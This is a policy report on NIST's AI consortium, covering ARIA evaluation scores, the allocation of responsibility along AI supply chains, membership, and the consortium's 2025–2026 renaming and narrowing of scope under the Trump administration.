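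Seven annotators then made 1,582 judgements on 508 conversations, and the users and red-teamers filled in questionnaires. The conversations were difficult to judge. In 964 initial judgements on risk, the annotators recorded a broken rule in 185 and none in 445, and could not tell in 111. The other 223 had no verdict because of how the annotator had answered an earlier question. In a smaller set that NIST (2025) called "calibrated", annotators recorded a broken rule in 49 of 267 judgements.

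NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. It published three examples, one for each task.

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Within each row, the fixed prompts and field testing gave different results. Application A looked almost free of risk until people used it, while application C looked much worse on the fixed prompts than with ordinary users. The rows can't be compared with one another, because both the application and the task differ.

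This weakly supports NIST's case for testing with people. There were few fixed prompts, with only three for TV Spoilers and eight for Meal Planner. The Meal Planner prompts included a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", and ordinary users may simply have asked for easier meals. The scores also had no margins of error, which NIST was still working on.

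In the field tests, the score based on users' own impressions was lower than the one based on annotators' judgements for application A (1.67 against 3.06) and application C (2.03 against 3.56). The questions were not identical, but we would expect such a gap if users missed some of the problems. For application B, the users' score was higher, perhaps because a spoiler is easier to notice than a false bus route.

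ARIA is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. NIST wants other organisations to use its methods, and on 18 September 2026 it published a planning manual for running similar evaluations. One of the renamed consortium's task groups is working on the annotation tools.

### Workstream 9: who depends on whom

NIST also asked for guidance on "the interdependencies between and among AI actors along the lifecycle". AI actors are the people and organisations that build, adapt, deploy or use a system, and often none of them can see the whole system.

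A hypothetical hospital buys a tool to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened and which drugs to continue. A software vendor built the tool on another company's language model. That company then releases an update that improves the model's average performance. The tool now writes smoother summaries, but when a patient's record is long, it sometimes leaves out a change in the dose of a blood thinner.

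| Party | What it can test | What it can fix | What it can disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model on general tasks, but not the vendor's finished tool or the hospital's records | The model itself; it can also keep the old version available | The update, the model's known limits and how it tested them |
| Vendor | The finished tool on sample records, before and after an update | Its instructions to the model, automatic checks on doses and the choice of model | Which model version it uses, its test results and faults that other customers report |
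| Hospital | The tool on its own records, and whether doctors notice mistakes | Its procedures; it can require a pharmacist's check or stop using the tool | Errors to the vendor, and the use of AI to staff and patients |

The hospital is the most likely to see the error but can't repair the model, and the developer, which can, may never learn of it. The vendor could catch the problem by repeating its tests after the update, if the developer tells it about the update. A sensible contract would therefore require notice of model changes, give the vendor time to test them, and set out who must report a dangerous error to whom.

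NIST's most relevant publication is the Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1 (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), a voluntary companion to the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. One of the twelve risks it covers is "value chain and component integration". DLA Piper (2024) summarised this as the risk that third-party components or data can make it harder to hold anyone accountable and can introduce errors along the chain.

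The profile suggests that organisations assess their suppliers, write quality and security requirements into contracts, and monitor third-party systems after deployment. It also recommends planning how to respond to incidents and what to use if a supplier's system fails. For the hospital, this might mean keeping a way to write summaries without the tool. But the profile covers third parties as one risk among many, and does not settle which company should carry out each task in a case like this.

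NIST's zero draft on documentation could help with part of the problem, because a vendor could use it to compare models before choosing one. An early version appeared as the *Extended Outline* (2025), and the 2026 draft lists the information that developers should or could publish about models and datasets. Public documentation is less useful for private matters such as a hospital's incident reports. The zero-draft topic closest to this workstream was a map of AI systems, which NIST left out of the pilot. It could have set out the roles and responsibilities at each layer.

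## Who joined, and what became of the consortium?

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the consortium on 8 February 2024, three months after the notice, with more than 200 member organisations. TechRadar's *Top tech firms sign up for new White House AI safety consortium* gives the number as 228. NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest, so most had not led to membership by the launch.

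### The members

The large technology companies joined, including Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as did OpenAI and makers of design and office software such as Adobe, Canva and Workday. Government Technology also lists universities, including Carnegie Mellon, Ohio State and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and the state technology agencies of California and Kansas. Civil society groups joined too, including the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that works on science policy. It announced its membership on launch day, and its chief executive said it was proud to help "ensure AI safety keeps pace with rapid advances" (FAS (2024)).

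The Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* described the consortium as the largest collection of AI test and evaluation teams so far, and set out plans to work with organisations from "like-minded nations". By May 2026, NIST counted more than 280 members. The published member list shows the consortium's breadth, but not how much work each member did.

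### Working groups and the promise of openness

At the launch, NIST said the consortium would contribute to guidelines on red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and watermarking synthetic content. Officials had proposed four working groups at the November 2023 workshop, but none of these priorities obviously matched the one on society and technology. We know of one early group by name, on chemical and biological security, because NIST announced in 2026 that it was restarting the group.

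Little else about the groups is public. NIST had promised in the notice that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". But when NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026, FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that the agency had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that it had been unclear from the beginning what the consortium was doing.

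NIST (2026) said in a notice that the consortium had brought organisations together to develop "science-based and empirically backed guidelines and standards" for AI measurement, "laying a foundation for global AI metrology". The notice's summary does not name any guideline, test or dataset that members produced, so an outsider cannot check the claim.

Some secrecy would be reasonable, because members may share commercial information that the law requires NIST to protect, and a group on biological security may discuss things that would help an attacker. But these concerns don't justify withholding meeting dates or a one-page description of each group's aims.

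NIST still promises openness on its consortium page, but it says on the application page that it will make the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, available to members.

### From the executive order to the AI Action Plan

The notice described the consortium as "in service of" the 2023 executive order. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal that order, saying it "hinders AI innovation", The National reported. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The consortium could continue because its legal authority came from statutes, including the one on research agreements, but it had lost the programme of work that NIST had created it to carry out.

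NIST soon changed the members' contract. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful*, a reprint of a report that the magazine WIRED published in March 2025, describes the new terms:

- "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" were no longer among the skills NIST expected of members.
- The agreement no longer mentioned tools for authenticating content, tracking its origin or labelling synthetic content.
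- It asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

Smith (2025), in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*, called the change short-sighted and pointed out that the previous agreement had encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs. Her objection is partly about measurement. A tester can compare a model's error rates for two groups of people, for example, but "ideological bias" has to be defined before anyone can test for it.

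The consortium belonged to the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. The consortium kept "Safety Institute" in its name for almost another year.

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan gave the consortium the new task of working with industry on a measurement science that would "promote the development of AI" (quoted in FedScoop). That month, President Trump also barred federal agencies from buying chatbots with what his order defined as partisan bias, including views associated with diversity, equity and inclusion (Michigan Public, 2025). The consortium's contract had used similar language since March.

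NIST has not given a date for any pause in the consortium's work, and its statements conflict. In its notice of 29 May 2026, it described the consortium's research as "ongoing". Two months later, it wrote in its FAQ that it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", which implies that they had largely stopped. NIST created the new application page on 19 December 2025, so it was probably preparing to reopen membership at least five months before it said so.

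### The notice of May 2026

The new notice, published as 91 FR 32007, renamed the body the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST based the notice on the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed in January 2025 to remove what he saw as barriers to American leadership in AI.

PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the notice, lists 13 focus areas. Several are parts of the economy or public services: healthcare, energy, agriculture, communication, and law enforcement and forensic science. The others are chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, privacy engineering, high-security AI data centres, authenticating digital content, monitoring AI after deployment, automation, and evaluation methods. NIST says it chose the application areas according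 to "current domestic priorities", and that activities may change as the government's priorities do.

Six task groups are to do the work. NIST described them as follows:

1. **AI TEVV Zero Draft** will help to write NIST's proposed standard on testing.
2. **Annotation for AI Risks & Validity** will support a tool kit for judging the risks and effects of AI, for use in NIST's ARIA programme.
3. **AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods** will collect and rank the open questions in the science of evaluation.
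4. **Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)** will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It will study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence.
5. **AI Documentation Cards** will write standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
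6. **Chemical and Biological Security** will share ways of measuring AI capabilities relevant to those fields.

BENGAL is the clearest departure from the 2023 notice, which did not mention intelligence work. NIST may also set up separate groups for national security research. NIST alone would decide which members could take part, and those members would have to meet extra security requirements.

The process changed little for ordinary applicants. There is no deadline, and NIST expects to review letters about twice a year. It encourages foreign organisations to apply and screens every applicant. Members must list in their contract everyone who works on the consortium's research, even people who help only briefly or informally.

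### What NIST kept and what it dropped

NIST has used almost the same sentence since 2023 to explain what the consortium's techniques and metrics are for. Only the ending has changed.

| Date | What the techniques and metrics should promote |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" |
| May 2026 | "the development and use of AI" |
| October 2026 | "the development of super intelligence (SI)" |

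NIST similarly shortened its list of reasons for expanding its AI measurement work. The 2023 notice gave four: to manage AI's broad risks, to help protect "the public and our planet", to reduce uncertainty in markets, and to encourage innovation. In the 2026 press release, Deputy Director Craig Burkhardt used nearly the same words but gave only innovation as a reason.

The list of expertise is shorter too. The 2023 notice had 17 fields, and the application page had 11 in October 2026. Seven fields have gone:

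- AI safety
- trustworthy AI
- responsible AI
- AI fairness
- AI red-teaming
- human-AI teaming and interaction
- socio-technical methodologies

The other ten remain, and the one new field is security vulnerabilities.

Some of these cuts probably matter less than others. "Trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" were so broad that an expert in either could apply under another heading. A red-teamer could apply as a specialist in security vulnerabilities, at least if they try to break into systems rather than get harmful advice from them. Someone who studies how nurses use an AI tool on a ward, or whether it works worse for some patients, would have more trouble finding a heading that fits. NIST also stopped asking for models and data that would support safe AI "through the AI risk management framework", and now asks for ones that enable the development of super intelligence systems.

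The consortium has kept more of the nine workstreams than of the original terminology. The table matches the workstreams with the new focus areas and task groups. The matches are approximate because the focus areas are only short labels.

| 2023 workstream | 2026 focus area | 2026 task group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Industry standards | None by name | TEVV Zero Draft; Documentation Cards |
| 2. Harmful capabilities | Chemical and biological risks; cybersecurity; evaluation methods | Chemical and Biological Security; Evaluation and Measurement Methods |
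| 3. Secure development and privacy | Cybersecurity; privacy engineering; high-security data centres | BENGAL, in part |
| 4. Testing environments | None by name | None |
| 5. Red-teaming | Cybersecurity, in part | BENGAL, in part |
| 6. Authenticating content | Authenticating digital content | None |
| 7. Workforce skills | None | None |
| 8. People and AI | Post-deployment monitoring, in part | Annotation for AI Risks & Validity |
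| 9. Dependencies between AI actors | Post-deployment monitoring, in part | Documentation Cards, in part |

Testing environments and workforce skills have no counterpart in either list, although workforce skills is still a field of expertise and NIST has launched a shared testbed outside the consortium. Content authentication was in the 2023 notice, disappeared from the members' agreement in March 2025 and returned as a focus area in May 2026, but without a task group.

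NIST presents the change as an expansion. It says the new name reflects "augmented goals", including building an AI evaluation ecosystem, investing in science that uses AI, and promoting American AI technology. The agency says much of the earlier work will continue and describes the change as a step in its strategy for American technology leadership. FedScoop saw a continuing trend away from safety. The National also noted that the new name omits the word "safety", and wrote that many people see the Trump administration's approach to AI as a reaction to President Biden's.

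The critics are right about the consortium's stated purpose, because NIST removed safety and responsible use from its description and added economic aims. Those aims were not entirely new, but at the 2024 launch Raimondo had paired them with safety, saying the consortium would help to "set safety standards and protect our innovation ecosystem". Their criticism of the planned research is weaker. A group on chemical and biological security is working on one of the most serious dangers of advanced AI, and most of the other groups are developing methods that a safety researcher would also want.

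### What members may say

Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment to their contract. By the end of July 2026, NIST had sent drafts to all original members with active agreements. Its figure of more than 280 organisations describes the old consortium, so we cannot tell from it how many have signed.

The amendment gives members a fixed three-sentence statement about the consortium. They may say that they are collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science, that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product, and where to find the two notices. NIST's guidance is that "any further public statements should not be made", and NIST will take "appropriate action" against members that go further. Members may repost announcements about the work on social media only if NIST published them first. A member that wants to publish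 an opinion article must send NIST the draft for clearance.

The rule is partly justified, because a company could use its membership to suggest that the government had approved its chatbot, and a standard disclaimer helps prevent that. But the rule also covers a university that wants to describe what its task group is doing, or a non-profit that thinks the group is working on the wrong problem. The Federation of American Scientists would need permission to publish its 2024 announcement under these terms. Since NIST has released so little about the consortium, restricting the members removes the other obvious source of information.

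### "Super intelligence" and the institute in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in websites, reports and other documents, except those whose wording comes from a statute. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that the order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence for the new term. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. It therefore covers spam filters, although AI developers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that outperforms people at almost everything.

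NIST had renamed its main web page on AI by the next day. The page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". On the consortium's application page, updated on 20 October, NIST invites experts in "Super Intelligence Metrology" and "Super Intelligence Governance" to join what is still called the NIST AI Consortium. The order changed the names of the fields but not their legal meaning, so it should make no difference to the research, though a newcomer could easily think it does.

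The institute has been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It lost two directors in 2026. The government hired the first in April and fired him within days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since then. The institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (Associated Press, via ABC News, 8 November). In August, Congress began asking why the institute had stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems.

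Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account from the news site The Information. In that version, three senior officials would move to the White House and report to its science and cybersecurity chiefs, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the institute. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money.

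It is unclear how much the institute's troubles affect the consortium. The Commerce Department placed the consortium under the institute in 2024, but NIST did not mention the institute when it relaunched the consortium in May 2026, and at least two of the task groups support projects that NIST runs itself. The institute's troubles may therefore affect the consortium less than they once would have.

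There is little public evidence that the work resumed in August as planned. NIST published a manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September and a draft on measuring uplift in November. Both cover subjects close to those of task groups, but neither shows that the groups have met. The October update to the application page shows only that someone was maintaining it, though not carefully, since the page still says that the first review of new applicants "will begin in June 2026".
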